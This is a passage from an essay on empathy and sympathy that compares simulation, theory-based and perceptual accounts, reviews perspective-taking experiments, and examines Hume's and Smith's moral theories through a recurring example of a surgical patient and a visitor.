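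Similarly, how strongly an observer's brain responds to another person's pain depends on how close he feels to the sufferer, and on whether he regards the pain as deserved or as necessary, as in a medical procedure. So the visitor's response to the patient may partly depend on his thinking that the patient needs the operation. A response that varies with what the observer already thinks can't be his only source of understanding. The visitor also couldn't learn from it that the patient is worried about gin. Working out beliefs and reasons involves other areas of the brain, and mirroring seems to contribute most when a face or movement plainly shows the person's state.

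### Thoughts as reasons

Suppose the patient gets off the table and walks out. The clerk may have expected this, if his register shows that most patients leave when they smell gin. What he might still not see is why leaving made sense to the patient. Heal and the philosopher Karsten Stueber have argued that he could see this only by thinking the patient's thoughts through for himself. Their arguments differ in detail, but together they go roughly as follows:

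1. To explain an action by someone's beliefs and desires is to show that these were his reasons for it. Showing that they came before it, or even caused it, is not enough.
2. A belief is a reason for doing something only in the light of the person's other relevant beliefs and desires. Thinking that the surgeon is drunk is a reason to leave if the operation can wait a week, but perhaps not if the patient will otherwise die tonight.
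3. No one has a general theory that picks out, for any situation, which of a person's thoughts are relevant.
4. People can nevertheless tell what is relevant when they think about a situation themselves.
5. So to recognize another person's thoughts as reasons, an observer has to re-enact them, using this practical ability of his own.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem, a name they took from research on artificial intelligence. Heal observes that the theory's defenders must suppose that the problem has a solution and that everyone learned it "at the mother's knee". This is a fair point against the idea that ordinary people use such a theory. But she says she has not proved that no such theory could exist, and without a proof the "only" in the conclusion is too strong. A machine that had learned from examples to pick out what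 was relevant would refute the premise only if someone could also extract from it a theory that people could understand.

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel had already given naturalists an answer to arguments of this kind. For Hempel, explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, given general regularities and the circumstances. Empathy may suggest an explanation, but it doesn't justify it. If the visitor imagines smelling the gin and finds that he would leave, he has learned something about himself, but he hasn't shown that people in that situation generally leave, or that this patient left for that reason.

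William Dray, a philosopher of history, replied that explaining an action by its reasons appeals to principles about what a person should do, and so needs no regularities. But Hempel pointed out that this explains at most why the patient should have left. He might have had an excellent reason to leave but left because he felt sick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stueber agrees with Hempel that explanations by reasons implicitly rely on generalizations about beliefs and desires, but he denies that generalizations alone can show that a particular belief was a reason.

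Hempel seems right about evidence. The visitor has to check his explanation, perhaps by asking the patient, because imagining it more vividly will not make it truer. But re-enactment can help him understand an explanation as well as suggest one to check. "He left because he thought the surgeon was drunk" means that the patient saw the surgeon's apparent drunkenness as a reason to leave, and someone who cannot see how it could be a reason only half understands the claim.

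People sometimes have to settle for a partial understanding of someone's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of school shooters, who may leave a manifesto. Readers can learn the shooter's motives from it and still be unable to grasp how anyone could treat them as reasons for murder. They can then only point out that isolated or depressed people sometimes act this way, which is the kind of thing they could have learned from the clerk's register.

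### Seeing fear in a face

Simulation and theory-based prediction both seem to assume that the visitor has to get from something he can see to something he can't. The phenomenologists, early twentieth-century philosophers who sought to describe experience as people live it, denied this. They accepted Lipps's criticism of the argument from analogy but not his theory of inner imitation. Edith Stein considered empathy an irreducible "type of experiential act", neither an inference nor a copy. Max Scheler went furthest, rejecting the idea that people first see a body moving and then work out what is behind it. On his view, the visitor sees fear in the patient's face and hears it in his voice, without having to become afraid himself.

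Dan Zahavi defends a modern version of this view, in which empathy is a kind of direct perception. It matches the experience of meeting a frightened person more closely than the four-step argument from analogy does. It also explains why a doctor can see at a glance that someone is terrified and stay calm.

But a perception can seem direct and still depend on processes the person doesn't notice, so the experience does not rule out simulation somewhere in the brain. The patients who can neither feel disgust nor see it in faces are also awkward for Scheler, because if seeing an emotion requires no copying, it is at least surprising that people lose both abilities together. A phenomenologist could answer that one part of the brain may serve two purposes without one being a copy of the other.

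The more serious limit is that a face doesn't show everything a person thinks or feels. The visitor can't see from the patient's face that the patient thinks the surgeon is drunk, and may not see the patient's fear if he hides it well. For such cases, philosophers sympathetic to this approach, including Shaun Gallagher and Daniel Hutto, appeal to stories and customs. They say people understand an action by fitting it into a familiar narrative, such as that of a nervous man who looks for an excuse to leave. This is plausible, but knowing how such stories usually go looks rather like having a theory.

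### Was Hume a simulationist?

Gordon traces simulation back to the sympathy of Hume and Smith. Smith's account fits more easily, since his observer first imagines the other person's situation and learns from this what that person feels. Nanay, in *Adam Smith’s concept of sympathy and its contemporary interpretations*, notes that several philosophers have treated Smith as a forerunner of simulation, while others have found in his work an early description of emotional contagion.

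In Goldman's three stages, the observer finds out what another person feels by being in a similar state himself. In Hume's account, the observer knows of the passion before he shares it. Hume writes that a passion caught by sympathy is "at first known only by its effects" and by outward signs. He also denied that anyone perceives another's passion directly, so he would have disagreed with Scheler.

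This puts Hume closer to theory-based prediction, though "theory" may be too strong a word for his visitor's habit of connecting irons with fear. Present-day theorists might call the habit tacit knowledge of a law, and Bohlin finds Hume's wording ambiguous on this.

In Hume's official account, the visitor doesn't discover what the patient feels by seeing how his own mind responds to a pretended situation, as simulation would require. The best reason for calling Hume a simulationist is that the visitor's idea of fear comes from himself. Under the copy rule, he can think of the patient's fear only because he has been afraid, and Hume adds that people never notice a passion in others without finding some parallel to it in themselves. But this gives the visitor only the material for his idea, and he needs the same material to predict fear by any method. The clerk also needs it to understand the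 word "frightened" in his register.

Lipps's objection might seem to apply to the visitor, who relies on his own past fear and has never felt anyone else's. Hume could perhaps answer that nothing in an impression of fear marks it as belonging to a particular person. When he looked into himself, he found particular perceptions but no self that had them. If so, a copy of the visitor's fear could serve equally well as an idea of the patient's. Hume would then have to explain what connects the idea to the patient, and the habit of associating fear with hot irons and trembling hands might do that.

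Within simulation theory, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that people reproduce other people's mental states in themselves from the claim that this is how they find out about those states. Hume made the first claim with great confidence, but his official account leaves no room for the second. Corsa, in *Kinesthetic Empathy*, reads Hume as holding that the strongest empathy requires seeing or hearing the other person's expressions, but even this is a claim about what makes the feeling strong, not about how people find out what others feel.

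On Hume's account, the clerk and the visitor know about the patient's fear in much the same way, since both infer it from experience. The clerk reasons from cause and effect, but he is in an office some distance away, where he can't see the irons or any trembling hands. He believes that the patient is afraid and gets on with his work. The visitor believes it too, but is so distressed that he may have to leave the room.

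## Imagining yourself in their place, and imagining them in it

Taking another person's perspective can mean either of two things. In imagine-self perspective-taking, the observer imagines himself in the target's situation, with his own character, beliefs and aims, and asks how he would feel. In imagine-other perspective-taking, he asks how the target feels in that situation, given what he knows about the target. According to *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress*, someone who imagines the other need not conclude that this person experiences events as he would. Smith described both without clearly separating them. Batson, whose list Pagotto reproduces, counts them separately among eight things that people have called empathy.

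### When the visitor is afraid and the patient is not

Suppose the visitor dreads surgery, but the patient has already been through two operations and now worries only about becoming a burden to his daughter. If a person's feelings depend on the situation and on who is in it, we can write them as f(situation, person). A visitor who imagines himself having the operation works out f(operation, visitor), which is terror. A visitor who imagines the patient having it is trying to work out f(operation, patient), which is calm about the operation and unease about the daughter. The answers agree only if the two men would react alike. A visitor who has never feared pain would make the opposite mistake and underestimate the terror of a patient who does.

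The visitor can't look up f(operation, patient), however. Telling someone to imagine the other person changes the question he is trying to answer but gives him no new information. If the visitor knows about the earlier operations, he can take them into account. If he has never met the man, he has only his own reactions and what he knows about people in general, so imagining the patient may give much the same result as imagining himself.

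### What each instruction makes people feel

In 1997 Batson, Early and Salvarani played people a radio interview with a person in serious need. They asked about twenty listeners to stay objective, about twenty to imagine how they themselves would feel in that person's place, and about twenty to imagine how the person felt. As *Emotion regulation of others’ positive and negative emotions* summarises the results, both imagining groups felt more empathy (roughly, empathic concern) than the objective group, but the listeners who imagined themselves in the person's place also felt more personal distress than either of the other groups.

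The objective group is an awkward baseline because its lower concern might mean either that imagination increases concern or that trying to be detached reduces it. In other experiments, people given no instructions usually felt about as much concern as people who imagined the other person's feelings. This suggests that most people think about a suffering person's feelings unless someone tells them not to.

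Lamm, Batson and Decety compared the two kinds of imagining again in *The Neural Substrate of Human Empathy* (2007), scanning participants' brains while they watched videos of people whose faces showed pain. Participants felt more troubled and alarmed when they imagined being in pain themselves, and more compassionate when they imagined the other person's feelings. Imagining themselves in pain also produced more activity in the amygdala, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* describes as involved in responding to threat or pain. Imagining the other person's feelings produced more activity in parietal areas that researchers associate with perspective-taking and the sense of agency, according to *Acute psychosocial stress and emotion regulation skills modulate empathic reactions to pain*.

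The extra distress appeared in both experiments, so it is probably the more reliable finding. *Empathy is not so perfect!* suggests that people feel more personally involved when they imagine themselves in the other person's situation, such as receiving a cancer diagnosis. This fits the example of the visitor who pictures the irons coming towards his own leg and has to leave the room.

In a study by Jackson and colleagues, participants rated a pain as more intense when they imagined having it themselves than when they imagined someone else having it. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether they exaggerated their own pain or underestimated other people's.

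Imagining what another person thinks or feels doesn't always keep attention on that person, though. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* cites work by Vorauer and Sasaki in which doing so led people to evaluate themselves. For example, a visitor who tries to imagine what a patient is thinking may start to wonder what the patient thinks of them.

### Starting from one's own view

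Nicholas Epley and his colleagues proposed in 2004 that people who try to take another's perspective start from their own and then adjust it. Their own perspective comes to mind quickly and with little effort, but adjusting it takes time and attention, and people tend to stop too soon. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) summarises the evidence that people's answers are closer to their own view when they have less time, attention or motivation. In one of the 2004 papers, Epley, Morewedge and Keysar concluded that children and adults start from an equally egocentric view, but that adults are better at correcting it.

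An adult version of the Sally and Anne test reveals the bias. Participants read that Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play, and that her sister then moves it to a red one and rearranges the containers. They estimate how likely Vicki is to look first in each container. Any extra probability they give to the red one suggests that their own knowledge has influenced their judgment of what Vicki believes. Eyal and colleagues found that asking people to imagine themselves in Vicki's place reduced this influence.

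But reducing egocentrism doesn't always improve accuracy. Suppose the visitor would rate his own fear at 9 out of 10, and lowers this to 6 for the patient. This cuts his error from 7 to 4 if the patient's fear is really 2, but raises it from 1 to 2 if the patient's fear is 8. In Hoch's 1987 study of married couples, husbands and wives would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had simply assumed that they agreed.

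Researchers can easily miss this because they often study people whose views are known to differ, such as buyers and sellers, or Republicans and Democrats. Any move away from one's own opinion is then likely to be a move towards the other person's. To show that perspective-taking gives real insight, an experiment must also include matters on which people agree, and test whether participants can tell these from the matters on which they disagree.

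### Does it make people more accurate?

Most people expect perspective-taking to help in understanding others. Eyal and colleagues described eight tests of this understanding to 336 people, and about 68 per cent predicted that participants would do better if they imagined themselves in the other person's place.

The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants mostly judged what emotion a stranger's face or posture showed, whether a smile was genuine, or whether someone was lying. Those told to adopt the stranger's perspective "as if you were that person" reported trying harder to do so, but they were slightly less accurate than those given no special instructions. In the next nine experiments, most participants predicted how a partner or a stranger would rate things like activities, films, jokes and works of art. Perspective-taking didn't help with this either, even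 when people were told to think carefully about their partner's personality, background and tastes, which is close to imagining the other.

Across all 25 experiments, perspective-taking reduced accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). The effect is small and did not appear in most of the experiments individually, so the evidence that perspective-taking does not improve accuracy seems stronger than the evidence that it reduces accuracy.

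However, Lobchuk and colleagues found that carers of cancer patients came closer to the patients' own symptom ratings when they imagined the patient's feelings than when they imagined having the illness themselves. *Comparing two types of perspective taking* warns that these studies had important weaknesses, including a poor measure of accuracy. Still, carers know a good deal about the patient and can use that knowledge when they stop consulting their own reactions.

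For their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years. In each couple, one partner predicted on a seven-point scale how much the other would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors used whatever method they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life, as if they were living it. The rest spent the five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the statements.

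| Method | Average error (scale points) | Exactly right, out of 20 | Predictors' own estimate of how many they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Taking the partner's perspective | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking helped, as one would expect, although the predictors still had to turn what their partners said into numbers. Those who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. Surprisingly, the predictors seemed unaware of how much asking had helped. Every group greatly overestimated how many answers it had got right, and confidence ratings did not differ reliably between the groups.

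The comparison is a little unfair as a test of perspective-taking. The statements covered things like a partner's views on the police, which writing about the partner's breakfast and journey to work may not bring to mind. Some of the people who could use any method had probably also taken their partner's perspective without being asked, since they too were trying to work out what their partner thought. So the experiments show only that telling people to imagine another's point of view more doesn't help, not that they would do as well without ever imagining it. In *Through a looking glass darkly*, Epley and Eyal (2019) conclude that perspective-taking is likely to increase accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and recommend asking the person directly.

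### Experiences one has never had

Asking has limits too, because people may lie or not know their own minds. Even an honest answer may be hard to understand if the patient describes a feeling the visitor has never had.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that human beings can't imagine what it is like to be a bat. Bats find their way by echoes, and people lack the physical equipment for such experiences. Nagel argued that people who imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day learn only what it would be like for them to behave as a bat does. In the psychologists' terms, they have imagined themselves in the bat's place, but they haven't learned what being a bat is like for the bat.

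The same difficulty arises between two people. Jackson's Mary has never seen red, so she apparently can't imagine what looking at a tomato is like for someone else. Even being in the other person's situation is not always enough. Someone who walks around a room in a blindfold learns what it is like to be suddenly unable to see, which may be very different from having been blind since birth.

Beliefs seem easier to imagine, since almost anyone can pretend to believe that the earth is flat and work out what else would follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boisserie-Lacroix and Inchingolo therefore distinguish empathy with another person's reasons from empathy with what that person's experience is like. The line between the two isn't sharp, though. In an example from Betzler and Keller, one person can share another's outrage only by also entering into the belief that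 someone has been rude and some idea of what counts as rude.

L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what it is like to be a parent until they become one. If so, they can't decide whether to have children by imagining how they would find it, which is how many people think they ought to decide. If people can't imagine even their own future experience, they will probably do no better at imagining the experience of somebody else who has children or has fought in a war.

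Part of Paul's problem may be easier to solve than it looks. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Gilbert and colleagues in which people predicted how they would feel during an event. Their predictions were more accurate when they had a report from someone who had been through it than when they had details of the event itself, although they expected the opposite. Someone wondering whether he would enjoy being a parent might therefore do well to ask parents. Paul could reply that he would learn from them how much he is likely to enjoy it, but not what it would be like.

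Peter Goldie's objection would apply even if the observer had already felt everything the target feels. Goldie distinguished imagining oneself in someone's shoes from imagining being that person, and he thought the second distorts what it tries to reproduce. A person's character mostly shapes his thoughts without his thinking about it. The calm patient isn't thinking about how brave he is. He notices the irons, and then his thoughts return to his daughter. To imagine being this man, a visitor who is not brave has to keep reminding himself to be brave, which is a thought the patient doesn't have. If the patient were torn about whether to go ahead, the visitor would also have to decide for him, though only the patient can make up his own mind.

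*Virtual Reality Not for "Being Someone"* points out that Goldie was not attacking the attempt to imagine oneself in another's situation. It equates his target with imagine-other perspective-taking, which seems hasty. Batson's instructions ask listeners to imagine how a person feels, which they can do without imagining that they are that person. The visitor can think "he is worried about his daughter" and dwell on what that must be like. Goldie's argument counts more against Smith's claim to exchange characters with the grieving father than against Batson's listeners.

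### Nobody has to become the patient

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Heidi Maibom and others answer that the observer takes on some attitudes he doesn't share and sets aside some of his own, while remaining aware that he and the other person differ. He isn't trying to become the other person. If becoming someone else is impossible, as Goldie argued, it makes little sense to judge empathy by how close it comes to that.

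This reply is right as far as it goes, but it doesn't give a standard for judging interpretations. If every interpretation comes from the interpreter's own perspective, a bad one might seem as good as any other. The encyclopedia's answer is that people can compare and argue about their interpretations, and that the person being interpreted, if alive, can object. This fits well with the experiment on couples. The best way for the visitor to check what they have imagined is with the patient, which doesn't require becoming him.

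Yuri Cath and Christiana Werner add that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. How much the visitor understands depends on what he has lived through and how much he resembles the patient. Cath calls testimony a kind of silver standard, second best to having had the experience but much better than nothing. This is one reason for recording the memories of Holocaust survivors while they are still alive.

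Most of the experiences people want to understand in one another are also complex, unlike seeing the colour red. A soldier's experience of war lasts for months and includes boredom, cold, friendship and fear, each of which most civilians have known in some form. Werner (2025) describes "empathic scaffolding", in which the observer listens to what people say about an experience, then adds to and subtracts from his own experiences to get nearer to it. Hume could have accepted this, since his copy rule allows people to build new complex ideas out of simple ones. His remark that he could not picture Paris in its true proportions also suggests how such efforts fall short. A civilian who has known boredom and fear may be just as wrong about how they combine in a war.

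These replies answer Paul's argument better than Nagel's. A childless person has cared for someone, lost sleep and feared for another's safety, and can draw on those experiences to imagine being a parent. We don't know whether any of our experiences are like a bat's experience of an echo, and no bat can tell us whether our attempts to imagine it are becoming more accurate.

### How alike do minds have to be?

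Hume's account of sympathy depends on human minds resembling one another, and so do his remark that people are mirrors to one another and the argument from analogy. "Resemblance" could mean at least two things here. People might all be capable of much the same feelings, or they might have the same feelings in the same situations.

Hume needs only the weaker claim to explain how the visitor can think of fear at all, and that claim survives the philosophical objections fairly well. The bat example is not a problem for it, since Hume was talking about people. Mary's case is a problem only if many people lack whole kinds of feeling that others have, and nearly everyone has been afraid. People born blind are an exception for colour, as Hume said.

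The stronger claim matters when the visitor infers fear from the irons, and the evidence for it is mixed. Zhou and colleagues asked people to guess how someone had felt about a series of emotive pictures. They guessed far better when they saw the pictures than when they watched the person's face, although people tended to overestimate how much they could learn from the face. The pictures would not have helped much unless most people felt roughly the same about them. The result also favours Smith's view that people learn more from someone's situation than from his expression.

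Opinions and tastes vary more. In one of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, people with no special instructions predicted strangers' opinions poorly, with a correlation of only 0.07 between predictions and real answers. Even couples were less alike than Hoch's study might suggest. In the experiment with 104 couples, predictors who used whatever method they liked had opinions that differed from their partner's by 1.77 points on average, while their predictions were off by 1.46. They were more accurate than if they had assumed their partner agreed with them, so they must have known something about where they differed.

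People can also allow for much stranger differences. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety had volunteers observe patients who felt pain from a soft touch but not from an injection. The volunteers' brain scans showed activity in frontal areas involved in attention, and the researchers concluded that understanding such patients depends on controlling one's egocentric view.

Hume's mechanism has no such control. He allowed for differences between people only by making sympathy weaker when they are less alike. A visitor who has little in common with the calm patient would feel less fear at the sight of the irons, but he would still not have the idea he needs, of a man who is worried about his daughter and not afraid of the irons. He could get that idea by asking, but nobody speaks to the patient in Hume's scene.

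## From shared feeling to moral judgement

Hume's moral theory does not require the visitor to know exactly what is on the patient's mind. Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment*, points out that Hume sometimes writes as if sympathy must reproduce the other person's exact passion, but that his account of approval needs only a rougher match. The idea of someone's pleasure must produce some pleasure in the observer, and the idea of pain some pain. A visitor who mistakes the patient's worry about his daughter for fear of the irons still feels something unpleasant on his behalf. To make a moral judgement, the visitor must turn his attention to someone whose character makes the patient's life better or worse, such as the surgeon.

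### From a character to a feeling about it

In Hume's view, people never judge a single action morally except as a sign of some lasting quality of mind. His account of how they judge such a quality has four steps, which we can apply to a careful surgeon:

1. The quality tends to please or benefit its owner or the people he deals with. A careful surgeon's patients recover more often.
2. An observer who considers the quality thinks of its usual effect, so the visitor forms an idea of the patients' relief.
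3. Sympathy turns this idea into a pleasure of the observer's own.
4. The pleasure of considering the surgeon's character in this way is approval, and the visitor calls the quality a virtue.

In the same way, a quality that tends to cause pain arouses disapproval, and people call it a vice. The word "tends" matters because even the best surgeons of Hume's day hurt their patients terribly, and an observer who shared only the pain of the moment would have thought them cruel.

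Hume held that a quality can please by being useful or immediately agreeable, either to its owner or to others. In the conclusion of his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), four people praise a man called Cleanthes. One says that he treats everybody fairly, another that he works hard at the law, a third that he enlivened a party, and a fourth that he has stayed cheerful through severe misfortunes. Their praise covers all four kinds of merit, and Hume says that a philosopher might take Cleanthes as a model of perfect virtue.

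Hume's main evidence that approval comes from sympathy concerns justice. A judge may have to take money from a poor man and give it to a rich one, so people can't approve of each just act for the good it does. They approve because the whole system of law benefits society, and they do so even when the society is in a distant country or age and they have nothing to gain. Hume argued that only sympathy could make them take pleasure in the good of such remote strangers. He then argued that if sympathy is enough to explain approval of justice, we don't need another cause to explain approval of generosity and similar qualities. Sympathy should work even more easily there, because a generous act helps a particular person, who is easier to imagine than a whole society. This argument shows that sympathy could explain most moral approval, but doesn't prove that it does.

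Hume also gives the example of a stranger whose chief merit is his skill in business, which has got him out of great difficulties. Hume esteems this man at once, and would rather do a favour for him than for somebody without the skill. The skill benefits only the stranger, so Hume's own interest doesn't obviously explain the esteem, though such a man might make a useful friend.

### Virtue in China and in England

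People feel more sympathy for friends than for strangers, and more for countrymen than for foreigners. Yet they esteem the same good qualities equally in China and in England. Hume himself raised the objection that if sympathy varies and esteem does not, esteem cannot come from sympathy.

He replied, in part, that every theory has this problem, because feelings about a character weaken with distance, wherever they come from. This reply has little force against someone who thinks that moral judgement comes from reason, but Hume believed he had already refuted that view. His main reply was that people correct for distance. A diligent servant may arouse warmer feelings in his master than Marcus Brutus does, the "renown'd patriot", as Hume calls him, who helped to kill Julius Caesar. But the master doesn't say that the servant has the better character, because he knows that he would admire Brutus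 far more if he were equally close to him. Similarly, a beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful.

Hume gives no figures, but suppose the servant's character would give a nearby observer 3 units of pleasure and Brutus's would give 10. If the centuries between Brutus and the master reduce that pleasure to a tenth, the master feels 3 units for his servant and 1 for Brutus. But when he says which is the better man, he compares the pleasure each would give a nearby observer, which is 3 units for the servant and 10 for Brutus.

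Hume calls the positions from which people make such comparisons "steady and general points of view", and most commentators call them the general point of view. An observer who takes this view considers how a man's character affects the man himself and those who deal with him. The observer ignores whether any of these people are the observer's own friends or countrymen, and whether the man's conduct helps or harms the observer's interests. The observer also allows for ordinary selfishness, and so doesn't blame a rival for opposing him when the rival has a good deal at stake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* gives the example of a student who receives an A for poor work because the professor favours her. She may be delighted, but if she is honest she won't call her delight moral approval.

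Hume had a practical reason for consulting the feelings of the person being judged and the people around him, and not the observer's own. Because interests differ, people who judged characters by the effect on their own interests would constantly contradict one another, and would contradict themselves whenever their circumstances changed. But the interests of the person being judged and the people around him are the same whoever is judging.

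Disagreements can arise even among people who are not selfish. In *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, Sayre-McCord (1994) imagines two parents, each of whom objects to how his child is treated by the other. Telling them to be less selfish would not settle the quarrel, because each is sympathizing with his child and not thinking of himself. To settle it, they need to consider the same group of people.

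### Virtue in rags

Hume's other objection to his own account concerns good people who can do no good. A generous man may be so poor, or so far from other people, that he never helps anyone. If people esteem virtue because they share the happiness it brings, they should have no esteem for him. Hume insists that "Virtue in rags is still virtue", and that people esteem such a man even when he is shut up in a dungeon or lost in a desert.

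Hume answered that the imagination follows general rules, so it responds to what a quality usually brings about, even when circumstances prevent that result. A well-planned house pleases people even if they know that nobody will ever live in it, and a strong, well-built man looks handsome even if he will spend his life in prison. In the same way, generosity usually makes people happy, so thinking of it brings the idea of their happiness to mind, whether or not a particular generous man can help anybody. Hume used the same kind of rule to explain why people blush for a fool who feels no shame.

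Hume admits that virtue pleases people more when it succeeds. But they know that a change of fortune could make any good man powerless, so they try to judge the man's character apart from his luck, much as they allow for Brutus's distance from them when they judge his character.

Such feelings have little influence on what people do. Hume's explanation was that a feeling can affect someone's taste without touching his heart. A badly planned house may displease a passer-by who wouldn't give a shilling towards rebuilding it. People can even find an enemy city's fortifications beautiful because they are strong, while wishing them destroyed. Similarly, a visitor could sincerely admire a devoted surgeon and still refuse to help pay for his hospital.

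The explanation is plausible, but it changes whose feelings the observer shares. In his answer about China and England, Hume said the observer sympathizes with the people who deal with the person judged. The man in the desert deals with nobody, so an observer who approves of him must be sympathizing with people who might have benefited. Hume's observer must therefore consider the usual effects of a character as well as its effects on the people actually present.

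### What changes when people correct a judgement

Hume hesitated over whether the general point of view changes what people feel or only what they say. He wrote that experience teaches people a method of "correcting our sentiments, or at least, of correcting our language" when the sentiments are too stubborn to change. He thought people seldom heartily love what is far away and brings them no benefit. He explained that when people blame a crime in a history book as much as one committed nearby, they mean that they know the old crime would arouse equally strong feelings if it were as close.

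This suggests that a moral judgement may be a belief about what people would feel. Rachel Cohon reads Hume along these lines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her reading is that moral judgements describe which character traits cause pleasure or pain in human spectators, so they can be true or false. A master who finds Roman history dull could then correctly say that Brutus was a better man than his own servant.

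But Hume also thought that people feel morality more than they judge it, and beliefs about feelings don't require much feeling. The clerk with his register of operations could compile a second register, of the traits that please people from the general point of view, and use it to evaluate every surgeon in the city without caring about any of them. Hume might reply that the clerk couldn't understand this register unless he had felt approval at some time. If so, feeling plays a part in learning to make moral judgements, but not necessarily in each judgement.

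Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*, argues that most commentators are wrong to think moral feelings need correcting. He starts from Hume's distinction between violent passions, which people feel as a disturbance, and calm ones, which they hardly notice. Detailed ideas can arouse violent passions, but general ideas arouse only calm ones. In Hume's example, the people of ancient Athens voted on a plan knowing only that it would benefit them greatly and was unjust. They rejected it, but Hume thought they would have found the plan harder to resist if they had known what the benefit was.

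Chamberlain applies this to character. Once an observer thinks of a trait as an instance of benevolence, he automatically feels the same calm approval for it, whether the person who has it lives in China or in England. His violent feelings, such as affection and gratitude, do vary with distance. On this reading, an observer who takes the general point of view chooses to express his calm feelings and not his violent ones.

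This would explain why it seems to take so little effort to call a distant benefactor good. But it fits the *Treatise* badly, because Hume says there that he can't feel as lively a pleasure from an ancient Greek's virtues as from a friend's, and that these feelings must vary with distance. Chamberlain is unsure what Hume intended in the *Treatise* and bases his case mainly on the later *Enquiry*. Even there, he has to treat a remark about correcting "love and approbation" as misleading.

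His reading also moves the difficulty to the choice of words. Chamberlain describes a colleague who never spends money on social activities. An observer who calls him prudent will approve, but if a friend persuades her that he is selfish, she will disapprove. The surgeon's friends might call him firm and the patient's brother might call him cruel, and each side would then have a calm feeling that matched its word. Partiality could influence the choice between these words as easily as it influences affection.

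### An observer with ordinary knowledge

Many philosophers have read Hume as an early defender of the ideal observer theory, which holds that something is good if a perfectly informed and impartial spectator would approve of it. Sayre-McCord lists John Rawls and Roderick Firth among them. Firth's ideal observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-ethical fact, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. In the most common versions of the theory, the observer also considers how a person's character affects everybody.

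Sayre-McCord argues that Hume's spectator is not an ideal observer and should not be one. People need a shared standpoint to settle their disagreements, so it has to be one they can take up. Nobody knows all the effects of the surgeon's character on everyone. If the patient's brother and the surgeon's friends tried to guess how an ideal observer would react, their guesses would probably differ for the same reasons that they already disagree. Sayre-McCord admits that this does not settle the matter, since rough guesses might be good enough.

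He compares the general point of view to the standard for judging colours. People count a box as red if it looks red to someone with normal sight in daylight. They could have chosen a different standard, and might do so if humans evolved to see ultraviolet light. But the present one is easy to apply and lets people agree that a box is red even when it looks brown under a lamp.

Hume's spectator needs to know only how a trait usually affects a limited group, which Hume calls a "narrow circle". For a surgeon this might be his patients, colleagues and family. The circle is larger for a statesman, whose character affects a whole country, but Sayre-McCord notes that Hume includes only the statesman's own country. This is a serious weakness, because a statesman who enriched his country by plundering its neighbours might be judged very favourably. Sayre-McCord replies that those who think everyone's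 pain should count must explain why anyone should care about people beyond the reach of sympathy. That is a fair challenge in general, but it doesn't justify Hume's exclusion of the neighbours, because a spectator can sympathize with people whose houses the army has burnt just as he can with anyone else he reads about.

### From sympathy to humanity

In the *Enquiry*, Hume mostly replaces his detailed account of sympathy with what he calls the principle of humanity, a disposition to prefer what benefits others to what harms them when one's own interests aren't involved. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doesn't explain there how the idea of someone else's pleasure becomes pleasure in the observer, and he doubts that anyone can. He therefore no longer needs the lively impression of oneself that caused serious problems in the *Treatise*.

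Hume observes that a man who calls someone his enemy or rival is speaking the language of self-love, and other people need not share his feelings. If he calls the same person vicious or depraved, he expects his whole audience to agree, so he has to choose a point of view that they can share. Hume argues that only the sentiment of humanity could be the basis of this second language. "One man's ambition is not another's ambition", he writes, but humanity is the same in everyone and extends to people in every country and age. Even if it were too weak to move a finger, it would still produce a "cool preference" for what is useful to mankind, enough for people to distinguish virtue from vice.

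Scholars disagree about how much had changed. Kate Abramson takes "humanity" to be shorthand for the extensive sympathy of the *Treatise*, in which the observer imaginatively enters into other people's interests. Chamberlain identifies humanity with the automatic sympathy that makes people enjoy a well-planned house nobody lives in.

This argument depends heavily on the doubtful claim that humanity is the same in everyone. Many people have admired fasting, celibacy and self-denial, which Hume dismisses as "monkish virtues". He says they serve no purpose and that only superstition could lead anyone to approve of them. If he can set aside every exception in this way, his claim about what all human beings approve of becomes very hard to test.

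### Smith on approval as agreement

According to Smith, an observer approves of someone when he can share that person's feelings. He imagines himself in the person's situation and compares what he then feels with what the person shows. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, judging that someone's passions fit their causes amounts to noticing that one fully shares them. Smith compares this to approving of opinions, since someone convinced by an argument can't help approving when it convinces others. Likewise, people who laugh equally hard at a joke can't think each other's laughter improper. If a man loudly laments a misfortune and the observer finds that he would feel much less in his place, the observer calls him weak.

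Smith complained that recent philosophers had mainly considered the effects of people's passions and neglected their causes. This applies to Hume, whose observer looks mainly at whom a trait helps or harms. Smith notes that people also blame a man's rage because the provocation was small. Suppose the surgeon holds a bitter grudge against an assistant who once dropped a bandage, but never acts on it. Hume could say that the grudge makes the surgeon miserable, but Smith could say that it is absurd, which seems closer to what people would think.

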